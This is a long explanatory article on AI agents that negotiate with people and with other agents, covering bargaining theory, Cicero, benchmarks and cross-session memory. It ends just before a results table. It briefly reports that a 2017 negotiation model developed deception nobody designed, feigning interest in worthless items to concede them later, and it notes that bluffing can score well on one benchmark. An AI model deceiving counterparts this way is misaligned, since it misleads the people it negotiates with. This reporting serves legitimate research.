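# Conversational AI in ongoing negotiations among AI agents and people

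## What does a negotiation consist of, and what can an AI agent do in one?

In a negotiation, two or more parties with partly different interests look for an agreement that each prefers to having none. People negotiate over salaries, rents, supply contracts and the use of shared equipment. Computer programs have negotiated since the 1990s, at first by exchanging offers in a fixed format. Newer programs use large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write replies, and they bargain in ordinary sentences with each other and with people. The concepts for judging how well programs negotiate come from economics and business-school teaching, and most are older than the software.

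### A supply contract with only a price

Suppose a manufacturer is negotiating with a supplier for a year's supply of parts, and another firm has already quoted it 100 (in thousands of euros) for the same parts. That quote is the buyer's outside option, what it gets if the talks fail. Textbooks call this the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, under *reservation price*, teaches negotiators to find their BATNA by listing the plausible alternatives, estimating each one's value and picking the best. The outside option sets the reservation price, the worst price a party would accept before turning to the alternative. The buyer's is 100. The supplier could sell the same parts elsewhere for 80, so its reservation price is 80.

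Any price between 80 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and this interval is the range of possible agreement. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write the buyer's limit as b, the seller's as s and the agreed price as p. The buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. These gains always add up to b − s, which is the surplus, or the total gain from the deal over both outside options. Here the surplus is 20, and a price of 85 gives the buyer 15 and the supplier 5. Haggling over price changes how the surplus is divided but not its size, and taking a share of it is called value claiming. If b were below s, no price would suit both, and the correct result would be no deal.

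Outside options also affect what each side can hope for. If the rival quote drops to 90 before anyone has made an offer, the buyer will refuse to pay more than 90, so the supplier can no longer hope for more, and the surplus in this deal shrinks to 10.

Delay also reduces what a deal is worth. Economists express this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a gain's value is multiplied for each round of delay. At 0.9, the surplus of 20 is worth 18 if the parties settle one round late and 16.2 after two rounds. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two perfectly rational parties would bargain if they took turns proposing and knew each other's limits. Call the proposer's share of the surplus x and the discount factor δ. The responder can refuse and become the proposer in the next round, but a share of x then is worth only δx now. The proposer therefore has to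 offer only δx, so 1 − x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, a buyer who opens keeps about 10.5 of the 20, and the price is about 89.5. As δ approaches 1, the division approaches an equal split, which John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution also prescribes for this case.

In this model, a party gets a larger share by being more patient. If the supplier is short of cash and its discount factor is only 0.8, the same buyer keeps about 14.3. A study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues summarise similarly found that more patient buyers paid lower prices.

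### Adding payment terms and volume

Now suppose the price stays at 90, but the supplier and buyer must also agree on payment time and volume. The supplier wants payment within 30 days, and the buyer wants 90 days. The supplier also wants a firm commitment to a large volume, but the buyer wants to commit to a small one because it is unsure of its own sales. Getting its way on payment is worth 30 points to the supplier and 10 to the buyer, while getting its way on volume is worth 10 points to the supplier and 30 to the buyer.

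| Settlement | Supplier | Buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split down the middle | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Supplier's payment terms, buyer's volume terms | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Buyer's payment terms, supplier's volume terms | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Supplier gets its way on both | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The even split wastes a third of the points, although it looks fair. Giving each side the issue it cares about more is called logrolling, and enlarging the surplus this way is called value creation. Value claiming continues, since either party can still ask for more in return for its concession. Many negotiations that look like simple haggling have room for value creation, because the parties can often find further issues to add, as the Program on Negotiation notes under *integrative negotiation*.

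Each party knows only its own column of the table and has a reason to keep it private. A supplier who admits that it badly needs cash may get its 30-day terms, or may get a demand for a lower price. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, describe an imbalance in which both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the side that discloses risks being exploited. So people misrepresent their positions. A buyer who insists on a limit of 88 and a supplier who insists on 92 may part without a deal, even though their true limits left 20 to share. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that skill alone cannot always prevent such failures. When both limits are private and a worthwhile trade is possible but uncertain, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if it also has to be voluntary, need no subsidy and give nobody a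 reason to misreport.

People sometimes miss gains even where they don't disagree. Yang and Nyarko cite a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which one in five agreements left out an outcome that both parties wanted.

### How the parties feel afterwards

Points and prices don't measure everything negotiators care about. In *What do People Value when they Negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu asked students, members of the public and professional negotiators what mattered to them. Negotiation theorists then sorted the 20 categories of answers. Their sorting produced four groups: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. Together these make up subjective value.

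In a single encounter, a negotiator can ignore how the counterpart feels about the deal, but the supply contract comes up for renewal every year. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better after the first round did better in the second, individually and jointly, even after controlling for the economic result of the first. Good feeling also predicted the wish to deal with the same counterpart again, while the economic result did not. The study covered only two rounds, and all the negotiators were human. Still, most experiments with AI negotiators end at the first agreement, so they cannot detect this effect.

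### Four jobs for a language model

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that sends messages and makes or accepts offers by itself. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose contract it is. It acts within a mandate, which sets out its goals, limits and permissions. The buyer's mandate might be to close below 100, keep the volume commitment low and refer any contract longer than a year to the purchasing manager. The counterpart is the party on the other side, human or AI.

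A language model can also help with a negotiation without being in charge of it. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) separates three roles by who proposes and who decides. An advisor suggests a move, such as offering quick payment in return for a flexible volume, and the person decides whether to make it. A coach criticises the person's own proposal before it goes out. A delegate, which is an agent in the full sense, makes the move alone while the person watches.

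In the experiment, 243 people in groups of three played three games in which they traded coloured chips. The same model helped them in every game, but as an advisor in one, a coach in another and a delegate in the third. More people preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%), yet only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' combined earnings, because people often changed or ignored suggestions from the advisor or coach. The game was stylised and did not allow free conversation, so the result may not apply to negotiating a supply contract.

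The fourth role, the mediator, serves both parties. Yang and Nyarko had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half the experiment, once a pair had a deal, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) interviewed each side in confidence and drafted a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The mediator kept the agreed price in 73 cases and added other terms, such as the date of payment or help with transferring the domain. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements had contained any term besides the price. Participants were probably candid with the mediator partly because the price was already fixed, so a buyer could admit to a deadline without having to pay more. Participants with a mediator were also more satisfied, by 0.74 on a seven-point scale, though some of this difference may come from the attention they received, since the other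 pairs had no comparable interview. Each pair met only once, so the experiment did not test repeated negotiations.

A mediator can also talk to each party before the two meet, as the system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) does. Its instructions are to ask about priorities and limits without suggesting an outcome. A second model checks every message before the person sees it.

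### A short history: formal offers, then learned dialogue

For most of their history, negotiating programs did not use language. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Program on Negotiation's AI Summit (2025) that negotiation had been a major focus of AI research since the early 1990s. The standard format was the alternating-offers protocol, in which an agent can make a proposal, accept the last one, or end the talks (*Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, 2020). In a simple strategy, the agent ranks all possible contracts by its own preference and proposes them in that order until the other side accepts or the remaining contracts are not worth having. More refined programs calculated their next concession from the time left and the counterpart's behaviour, a method that *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh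 and Zhao, 2026) traces to work from 1998.

Such programs have competed against each other since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. The competition grew from 7 participants in its first year to 42 teams in 2025, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. In one 2025 scenario, a job hunter bargains with several employers in turn over salary and office days, and only the best deal counts. Another league simulates a supply chain in which factories deal with the same partners day after day, so it is one of the few settings with something like a continuing relationship. Its winners relied on cautious rules of thumb about costs and rarely modelled their opponents in detail.

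*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), from Facebook, introduced the first system to learn the words and decisions of negotiation together. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. A neural network trained only to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then had it practise against a copy of itself, rewarding it for the points it scored. They also added a planning step in which it simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidate messages and sent the one with the best expected score.

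The result is an early warning against treating talks between agents and talks with people as the same. In single encounters with the imitating network, the improved system reached a deal 94% of the time and averaged 8.3 points to the network's 4.2. In single encounters with people, it reached a deal only 57% of the time and averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2. Many people chose zero points over giving in when the system kept repeating its demand, and its practice partner had never done this.

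Later systems often chose a move separately from wording it. Cicero, Meta's player of the board game Diplomacy, for example, combined a language model with a planner. With general language models, developers no longer needed to train a negotiator. Entrants to the older competition submit a program, but in a contest that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran at MIT (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025), 253 people submitted plain-language instructions. The same model followed all of them, in about 120,000 negotiations. The organisers scored the agents on value claimed, value created and the counterpart's subjective value. Companies have also adopted automated negotiation; Walmart was using it with suppliers by 2022.

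### What conversation adds to an offer, and what it costs

A program that rejects an offer of 95 under the alternating-offers protocol gives no reason. In conversation, the supplier can explain that its steel costs have risen, ask whether the buyer could pay sooner, raise an unlisted issue such as delivery dates, or promise priority next year. Researchers have also tried to build some of this into formal systems. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) lists one such protocol, argumentation-based negotiation, which attaches justifications and rebuttals to offers.

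In the best field evidence, talk helps negotiators reach a deal, at least when they are people, though economic theory gives little reason to expect this because anyone can say anything. Until May 2016, buyers and sellers on eBay's German site could exchange only numbers. eBay then let desktop users, but not mobile users, add a message of up to 250 characters. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to isolate the effect of messages in 3.3 million negotiations, of which 44% ended in a sale. Bargainers who used messages were eight percentage points more likely to reach a deal, so 14% fewer negotiations failed. The effect grew over four weeks. Sellers, who come back often, converged on similar ways of writing, and messages that resembled those of experienced sellers succeeded more often. Buyers, most of whom appeared only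 once, did not show this learning.

Messages in ordinary language can be ambiguous. Bergemann and colleagues note that an agent who writes that similar parts sell for 92 may be making an offer, floating a possibility or quoting the market. In their test system, agents therefore submit binding offers through a separate command, and ordinary messages are not binding. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), agents talk freely for up to six rounds, and then both file the final contract in a fixed format. If the two versions do not match, there is no deal. Lewis and colleagues had a similar rule, which was useful because their system sometimes opened a message with "deal" and then made a counteroffer. Its human partners found this frustrating.

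Conversation also lets negotiators lie. An offer of 95 makes no factual claim, but the statement "we cannot go above 90" can be false, and the supplier usually cannot check it. The 2017 system developed a form of this deception that nobody had designed. It asked for items that were worth nothing to it, then gave them up as a concession.

Negotiations can also include terms that no one can score or check. In a formal protocol, every contract comes from a list, and each party can work out what each entry is worth to it. A supplier's promise of "priority treatment" in a shortage is not on such a list, and the buyer will learn its value only when a shortage comes. The channels that now carry messages between agents do not solve this problem. Albayaydh and Zhao examined Agent2Agent, a widely used standard from Google, and found that it governs how agents discover each other and pass on tasks but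 does not check whether the deal they reach is efficient, or even better for each side than no deal.

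## How does a conversational agent negotiate, turn by turn?

An agent that negotiates the supply contract for the buyer needs to know what the buyer wants before the supplier writes anything, in a form that lets it compare offers. A purchasing manager may struggle to say how many points late payment is worth, but can usually choose between a small order with quick payment and a large order with late payment. Software can calculate how much weight each term deserves from enough of these choices. Most of the experiments below instead give the agent a finished scoring formula, so they do not measure how often an agent bargains well for the wrong goals.

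The mandate turns these preferences into instructions. In Bergemann and colleagues' system, the prompt states the agent's hard limits and the formula for its gain, and it forbids any deal with a negative gain. Before each decision, the agent must follow four steps: identify, recall, calculate, decide. The prompt also gives tactical advice, such as opening with a precise number and making each concession smaller than the last to signal that a limit is near.

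### Five turns over the supply contract

Suppose the price stays at 90, and the purchasing manager wants at least 15 points from payment and volume together. On each issue, terms halfway between what the two sides want earn each side half its points. The agent knows the supplier also has 40 points to win across the two issues, but not how they are divided, so it first guesses 20 for each.

The supplier opens by asking for payment within 30 days and a firm commitment to the large volume. These terms would give the supplier all 40 of its points and the buyer none. Because the supplier asked for everything, the agent learns little about the supplier's priorities and keeps its earlier guess about them.

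In the second turn the agent writes: "Our sales are hard to predict, so a large commitment is risky for us. We could pay within 60 days. Which matters more to you, fast payment or volume?" The supplier may reply with useful information, but the agent has now revealed which issue matters more to the buyer.

The supplier replies that 60 days is too long because its cash is tight, but that it could accept a medium volume if the buyer pays within 30 days. Because the supplier has conceded on volume but not on payment, and its explanation fits its offer, the agent raises its estimate for payment to 28 points and lowers the one for volume to 12.

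The supplier's offer is worth 15 points to the buyer, so the mandate would allow the agent to accept. But the agent can use the new estimate to look for a better package. Payment within 30 days with the small volume would give the buyer 30 points and the supplier an estimated 28. The agent asks for slightly more to leave itself room to concede, offering payment within 45 days if the volume stays small. In the fifth turn the supplier agrees to the small volume but insists on 30 days.

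| Turn | Offer | Agent's estimate of the supplier's points (payment / volume) | Supplier's actual points | Buyer's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier: 30 days, large volume | 20 / 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | Agent: 60 days, small volume | 20 / 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | Supplier: 30 days, medium volume | 28 / 12 | 35 | 15 |
| 4 | Agent: 45 days, small volume | 28 / 12 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 5 | Supplier: 30 days, small volume | 32 / 8 | 30 | 30 |

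The last offer is worth 30 points to the buyer, 2.5 fewer than the agent asked for. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting the full 32.5 one round later would be worth only about 29.3 points today (32.5 × 0.9), so accepting now is better. Other agents follow simpler rules. The agent in *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) accepts only an offer at least as good as its own most recent one, so it would reject the 30 points. It walks away if the counterpart concedes nothing for three turns in a row, or if the counterpart twice offers less than the agent's outside option despite a warning.

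The agent then has to record the deal, and "small volume" has to become a number of parts. In *TradeWar* (2026), a test in which agents negotiate tariffs and shares, each message can include a structured proposal with its ordinary text. Before anyone signs, a conventional program checks that the proposal names the right parties, uses a supported type of term, stays within the permitted values and matches the agent's current plan, but not whether the deal is good. A promise of "priority treatment" would fail such a check unless the parties rewrote it as something measurable, such as delivery within ten days of an order.

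### Three designs

The simplest design leaves all of this to one prompted model, which reads the mandate and the conversation so far and writes the next message. The prompt can ask for intermediate steps. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), which deals with repeated negotiations, the model lists five possible strategies at every turn and chooses one based on its past dealings with the opponent before it writes. This design is cheap and can handle issues that nobody listed in advance, but nothing outside the model keeps its offers consistent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer run by a small model, GPT-4o-mini, that offered $480, lowered its own offer to $475 and then $450, and later returned to $480 and closed the deal there.

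A second design adds a scaffold, software that records both sides' aims and has the model set a goal for each round before it writes. After the third turn above, the record would show that the supplier won't move on payment but will on volume, and the goal for the next round would be to trade one for the other. The model still chooses the offer. Zhu and colleagues tested such a scaffold in PieArena, where it helped weaker models far more than the strongest ones.

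In the third design, a planner chooses the move and a language model only puts it into words. Kwon and colleagues' agent works largely this way. It asks about the counterpart's preferences early on, and checks whether later offers fit the answers. At each turn it classifies the counterpart as generous, neutral or greedy, according to whether its latest offer asks for fewer, equally many or more points for itself than the one before. The agent then sets a number w between 0 and 1 and has a solver find the package that maximises

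own points + (1 − w) × counterpart's estimated points,

with a cap on its own points. At w = 1 the counterpart's interests do not count. The agent set w at about 0.9 on average against greedy counterparts and about 0.3 against generous ones. It repeats the calculation with slightly different values to get several candidate offers. A language model playing the counterpart then rates how acceptable each one is, and the agent combines these ratings with a judgement of which tactic fits the moment.

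Kwon and colleagues tested the agent in 100 simulated one-off negotiations per condition, in which two campers divide supplies. When the talks ended in a deal, the agent averaged 24.3 points with the solver and 20.8 without it. Its counterpart's average fell from 16.8 to 14.5, so most of the gain came from value claiming. The agent also walked away from 16% of the talks with the solver, compared with 4% without it. When failed talks are included, the solver's advantage shrinks to about one point (21.2 against 20.1). Against counterparts instructed to be greedy, the agent walked away 85% of the time.

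### Cicero, and what followed

Meta's Cicero is the best-known planner of this kind. It plays Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they talk privately in pairs and then all move at once. Players need allies to gain territory, but no promise is binding, so they have to judge which allies will keep their word.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and trained it further on almost 13 million messages from online games between people. A model that only imitates such messages does not write them to achieve a goal, so they labelled each message with an "intent", the moves that sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. The model learned to write messages that fit a given intent, which the planner supplied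 during play. If the planner chose a move into Bulgaria with an ally's help, the language model would write a message asking the ally for that help.

To choose a plan, Cicero first predicted what everyone else would do. It assumed that each player maximises

expected value of the moves − λ × distance from typical human play.

"Typical human play" comes from a model that imitates people and takes the conversation into account. When λ is large, Cicero predicts that people will do what they usually do after such a conversation, which often means keeping an agreement, and when λ is small, it predicts that they will do whatever benefits them most. A promise therefore raises the predicted probability of the promised move, but by less if the player would gain from breaking it. Cicero then chooses its own best response to these predictions and revises the plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

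A last stage filtered out nonsense, messages that contradicted the plan, and messages that would hurt Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack to its target. The filter for harmful messages mattered because Cicero based its messages on the moves it actually planned to make. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes this honesty in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) as a strategic choice. Experts who rated messages from 126 game situations found 93% of them consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the board.

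Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Diplomacy involves the same players over many turns, so it resembles a continuing relationship more than a single sale does. But Cicero modeled only how its messages would affect moves in the current turn, not how they would affect its relationships later in the game.

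Cicero's success evidently came mostly from its planning rather than its talking. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 more games between Cicero and people, of which Cicero won 20. The researchers recorded the moves each player planned before the talks began, and counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient then made the suggested move without having planned it. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts to persuade each other. The players knew that an AI was taking part and often worked out which player it was, which may have made them less willing to listen. In another 180 games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 territories over sending random messages, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while starting as France instead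 of Russia added 2.8.

Later work has improved the planning and let general models play Diplomacy. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose moves one unit at a time. The model beat Cicero in the version of the game without messages, using 1.5% as much training data. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a scaffold that lets language models play the full game without special training. The scaffold describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, keeps a private diary for each player and labels every other player on a scale from enemy to ally.

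Larger models generally did better in these games, but instructions also mattered a lot. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to urge attack, the small model Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten instead of three. Exchanging messages could even hold a strong player back. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 scored clearly higher than Kimi-K2, but with messages the difference was too small to be meaningful. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relationships made it less likely to take territory from its allies. Most such studies look mainly at who wins, but *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics in people's and models' messages.

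### Knowing what the counterpart wants is not enough

In the supply contract, the agent worked out that the supplier cared most about payment and used this to get the small volume. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use what they know about the other side's priorities. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. The researchers randomly set how much each term mattered to each copy. In some negotiations they gave the buyer, the seller or both a ranked list of what the other side cared about. They ran 100 one-off negotiations in each condition and scored the results from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

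| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller did worse by a margin small enough to be chance, and there is no sign that the information gave it an advantage. When each side knew what the other wanted, their joint score rose slightly, so the information helped create value even though it did not help its holder claim more.

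The agents had understood the information. The researchers compared the beliefs in the reasoning that the agents wrote before each offer with the counterpart's true priorities. For informed buyers, accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the talks. But when an agent made a concession, its gain on the terms it valued most was usually close to zero or negative. Sellers in particular moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted without asking for anything back. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors or warranties, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price for it. In the supply contract, an agent with this habit would grant payment within 30 days and leave the volume at medium, ending with 15 points instead of 30.

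The first price that either side named predicted the final price much better than the weights that buyer and seller placed on price. This pattern alone does not prove that opening prices affect the final price, because the researchers did not set the openings. When Oh and colleagues had the seller of a camera open at $520 instead of $550, the average final price fell by between $5 and $15 for all three buyer models they tested. Letting the buyer name the first price lowered the average further for two of the three.

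As a remedy, Cosentino and colleagues also required each agent to state, before every offer, what it would give, what it wanted in return and the exact package. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to being efficient.

The likely reason is that the template organises only one message at a time, while a trade needs two sides and often several turns. Suppose the buyer offers faster payment for a smaller volume, and the supplier replies by offering earlier delivery for a higher price. Each message proposes a sensible trade, but the second does not answer the first, and after a few such exchanges the parties are no closer to agreement. The researchers saw proposals interfere with each other in this way in their transcripts. They suggest that agents need either to predict the counterpart's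 replies and search through sequences of offers, or to train on whole negotiations instead of single messages. They obtained their main results with one model and repeated the experiments with another, DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Finding where an agent goes wrong

When two language models negotiate, either one may have caused a bad result. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its test, TERMS-Bench, by replacing the agent's counterpart with a program. For each negotiation, the program draws a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and an attitude (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), then uses fixed formulas to decide what to offer and accept. A language model puts these decisions into words but cannot change them. The researchers therefore know exactly what the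 agent should have worked out, and can calculate how well an almost perfect negotiator would have done.

In TERMS-Bench, each agent negotiated a price in 1,800 encounters. In a third of them, no price could suit both sides. The paper reports six measures, shown here for three of the 13 models and for a rule that always concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | Simple rule |
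|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals reached when one was possible | 99.3% | 99.9% | 52.2% | 99.9% |
| Share of the surplus won in those deals | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Share of the surplus won, counting failed talks as zero | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Deals reached when none was worthwhile | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Error in estimating the counterpart's hidden traits (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
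| Talks with a serious rule violation | 0% | 0.06% | 0% | 0% |

Neither closing many deals nor estimating accurately guaranteed a large share of the surplus. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, closed the most deals of any model but won much less of the surplus than Anthropic's Claude. Grok 4.20, which made the most accurate estimates about its counterpart, won only a middling share (0.60).

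Some versions of the program gave honest hints about their attitude in their messages, while others kept their language neutral. All 13 models won less against the versions that gave hints, even though those messages contained more information. According to the researchers, friendly messages led agents to concede too much, and pressure also made them negotiate worse.

To find out why an agent falls short, Zhang and colleagues had it repeat the same encounters with more help. First they gave it the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden traits, calculated from the conversation so far. Then they told it the traits outright. If the probabilities help, the agent had been drawing poor inferences. If only being told the traits helps, it struggles to decide under uncertainty. If it still falls short after being told the traits, it cannot act well on what it knows.

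For GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, 98% of the gap to the calculated best strategy was of this last kind. For Claude Opus 4.7, providing the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap, but providing the full truth closed all of it. A strong model can thus use information about its counterpart when that information is certain and price is the only issue. Knowing the supplier's reservation price tells the buyer almost exactly what to offer. With a ranked list of ten priorities, like the one in the car experiment, the agent still has to construct a trade.

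TERMS-Bench repeated the test with price data for 831 products from Amazon, and the ranking of models barely changed. But the program's formulas don't account for how an agent words its messages, so the benchmark can show whether talk misleads an agent, but not whether the agent can persuade anyone.

### Training a better buyer

A diagnosis does not by itself improve an agent. Oh and colleagues tried to do so by giving buyers a score to aim for. Their test, AgoraBench, has nine market settings, including monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. Their score, MERIT, adds up three quantities:

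- *Consumer surplus*: (buyer's limit − final price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)
- *Negotiation power*: (seller's opening price − final price) / (seller's opening price − seller's cost)
- *Acquisition ratio*: how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted, measured by comparing the two descriptions

Suppose the supplier opens at 110, its cost is 80, the buyer's limit is 100 and they settle at 90. Consumer surplus is 10/20, or 0.5, and negotiation power is 20/30, or about 0.67. If the parts are exactly right, the acquisition ratio is 1. Weighting these three quantities by about 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10 and adding them gives the buyer a score of about 2.2 out of a possible 3.

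The researchers fitted the weights to a survey in which 180 people compared pairs of negotiations and chose the better one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MERIT scored 0.80 at matching their choices, and profit alone scored 0.68. MERIT had an advantage in this comparison because its weights were fitted to the same survey.

The first way to use the score is to put it in the prompt. The agent then uses the seller's concessions to estimate the seller's cost and calculates what each possible price would score, instead of planning vaguely to "push a little further". Oh and colleagues tested this with six recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in single encounters with a seller run by DeepSeek-V3.2. The average score rose from 1.58 to 1.75 when one product was for sale and from 1.54 to 1.79 when there were several.

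They also tested a planner that raised the buyer's offer on a fixed schedule from 50% to 100% of its budget. With one product for sale, it reached a deal only 36% of the time, compared with 96% for the ordinary prompt, because the schedule did not adjust to the seller's behavior.

The second way is to train the model on negotiations that people in the survey preferred. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, was trained on examples from only one kind of market and then negotiated in all nine settings. Its score with several products for sale rose from 0.99 to 1.46, and its rate of deals rose from 65% to 93%. With a single product, its score was 1.33 both before and after training, and the prompt alone did better, at 1.41.

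Part of the improvement from the prompt is expected because the agent learns the formula the researchers use to grade it, but prices and profits showed a similar pattern. MERIT also leaves out the seller's view of the deal, so a buyer that gets a low price by bluffing can score well even if the seller would never deal with it again.

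## How does an agent remember a counterpart from one negotiation to the next?

When the supply contract comes up for renewal, the supplier's sales manager will remember last year's talks, but the buyer's language model won't. Training sets the numbers inside the model that determine its replies, and negotiating does not change them. Each time the model writes a message, the scaffold sends it the mandate and the conversation so far, and the model retains nothing afterwards. Even within one session, the model can refer to the opening offer only because the scaffold resends it every turn.

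An agent remembers a supplier through the text that its scaffold, the software around the model, stores between sessions and puts back into the context window. The window limits how much text the model can take in at once. When software replaces a long history with a shorter version, the model no longer receives whatever that version leaves out, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out.

The agent has to use that text to recognise when a message comes from the same supplier, recall what the supplier promised, and learn its preferences and style. It also has to keep the buyer's position steady if the company replaces the model.

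### Forty sessions with one supplier

Suppose the buyer's agent and the supplier hold forty sessions of 3,000 tokens each, or 120,000 tokens in total. In session 3, the supplier offered "free delivery if volume passes 500", and the agent accepted. Before session 41, the buyer decides to order 520 parts. Whether the buyer gets free delivery may depend on how the scaffold stored the earlier sessions. The table compares four storage methods; all sizes except the transcript's are assumed.

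| Method | Tokens to read before session 41 | What remains of the concession | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 120,000 | The exact words, more than 110,000 tokens back | Nothing, but the model may overlook it |
| Running summary | 1,000 | Perhaps "free delivery on large orders" | Numbers and conditions |
| Searchable notes | 2,000 | The exact words, if the search finds them | Whatever the search misses |
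| Structured record | 1,500 | Free delivery; over 500 parts per order; session 3; in force | Tone, reasons, anything without a field |

The full transcript is the most expensive to use. If the agent writes five messages in session 41, the scaffold sends the 120,000 tokens five times. The transcript may also outgrow the model's context window. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave every model a window of 128,000 tokens and deleted about 60,000 of the oldest whenever the total reached 120,000. That rule would delete sessions 1 to 20, including the concession, just before session 41. A larger window postpones the problem, but models also become less accurate as their input grows, even when it still contains every relevant fact. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85%.

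To keep a running summary, a model writes a new summary after each session from the old one and the new transcript. The summary that records the concession after session 3 is therefore rewritten 37 times before session 41. If each rewriting independently has a 98% chance of keeping the condition, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.98³⁷, or about 47%. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that the agent can't tell from the summary alone that something is missing or wrong.

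Searchable notes avoid rewriting. The scaffold saves the original messages, or short notes on them, and retrieves the ones that best match the current question. A search for "delivery cost" would probably find the supplier's offer. But if the parties raised the threshold to 800 in session 19, the agent needs that message too, and both dates. The agent can also lose the terms of an agreement that refers back to an earlier message. In *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, Kim and Koch (2026) tested a policy that kept all of a user's messages but only the most recent replies. With this policy, one of their two models recovered directly stated requirements more often than when it saw only the latest messages. It did worse when the user had merely accepted an earlier offer, because the policy had dropped the message containing the offer. The other model failed at almost everything.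 An agent that keeps "we accept your delivery terms" but not the supplier's message has the same problem.

A structured record has a field for each part of a commitment, such as the party, term, condition, date and status. To fill it in, the agent has to ask whether "500" means parts per order or per year, which the supplier's sentence left open. Asking in session 3 could prevent an argument in session 41. The record would probably omit why the supplier offered free delivery (its truck passes the buyer's factory anyway), although this would be useful to know when bargaining over the next contract. The agent in *TradeWar* also records what happened after each deal, which matters because exporters in that simulation sometimes lack the capacity to deliver everything they agreed to.

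Developers can combine these methods. The memory system in *Momento* (2026) keeps recent text word for word, condenses older text from the same conversation and queries a database for earlier sessions. For a contract, each entry in the structured record could also point to the original message.

### Tests of recall

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, compared several of these methods on two sets of questions about long conversations. They also tested six systems that use a language model to turn the conversation into summaries, extracted facts or linked notes. Qwen3-30B, an open model, answered the questions in every case. The first results column shows the percentage of correct answers, and the second shows an average score out of 100.

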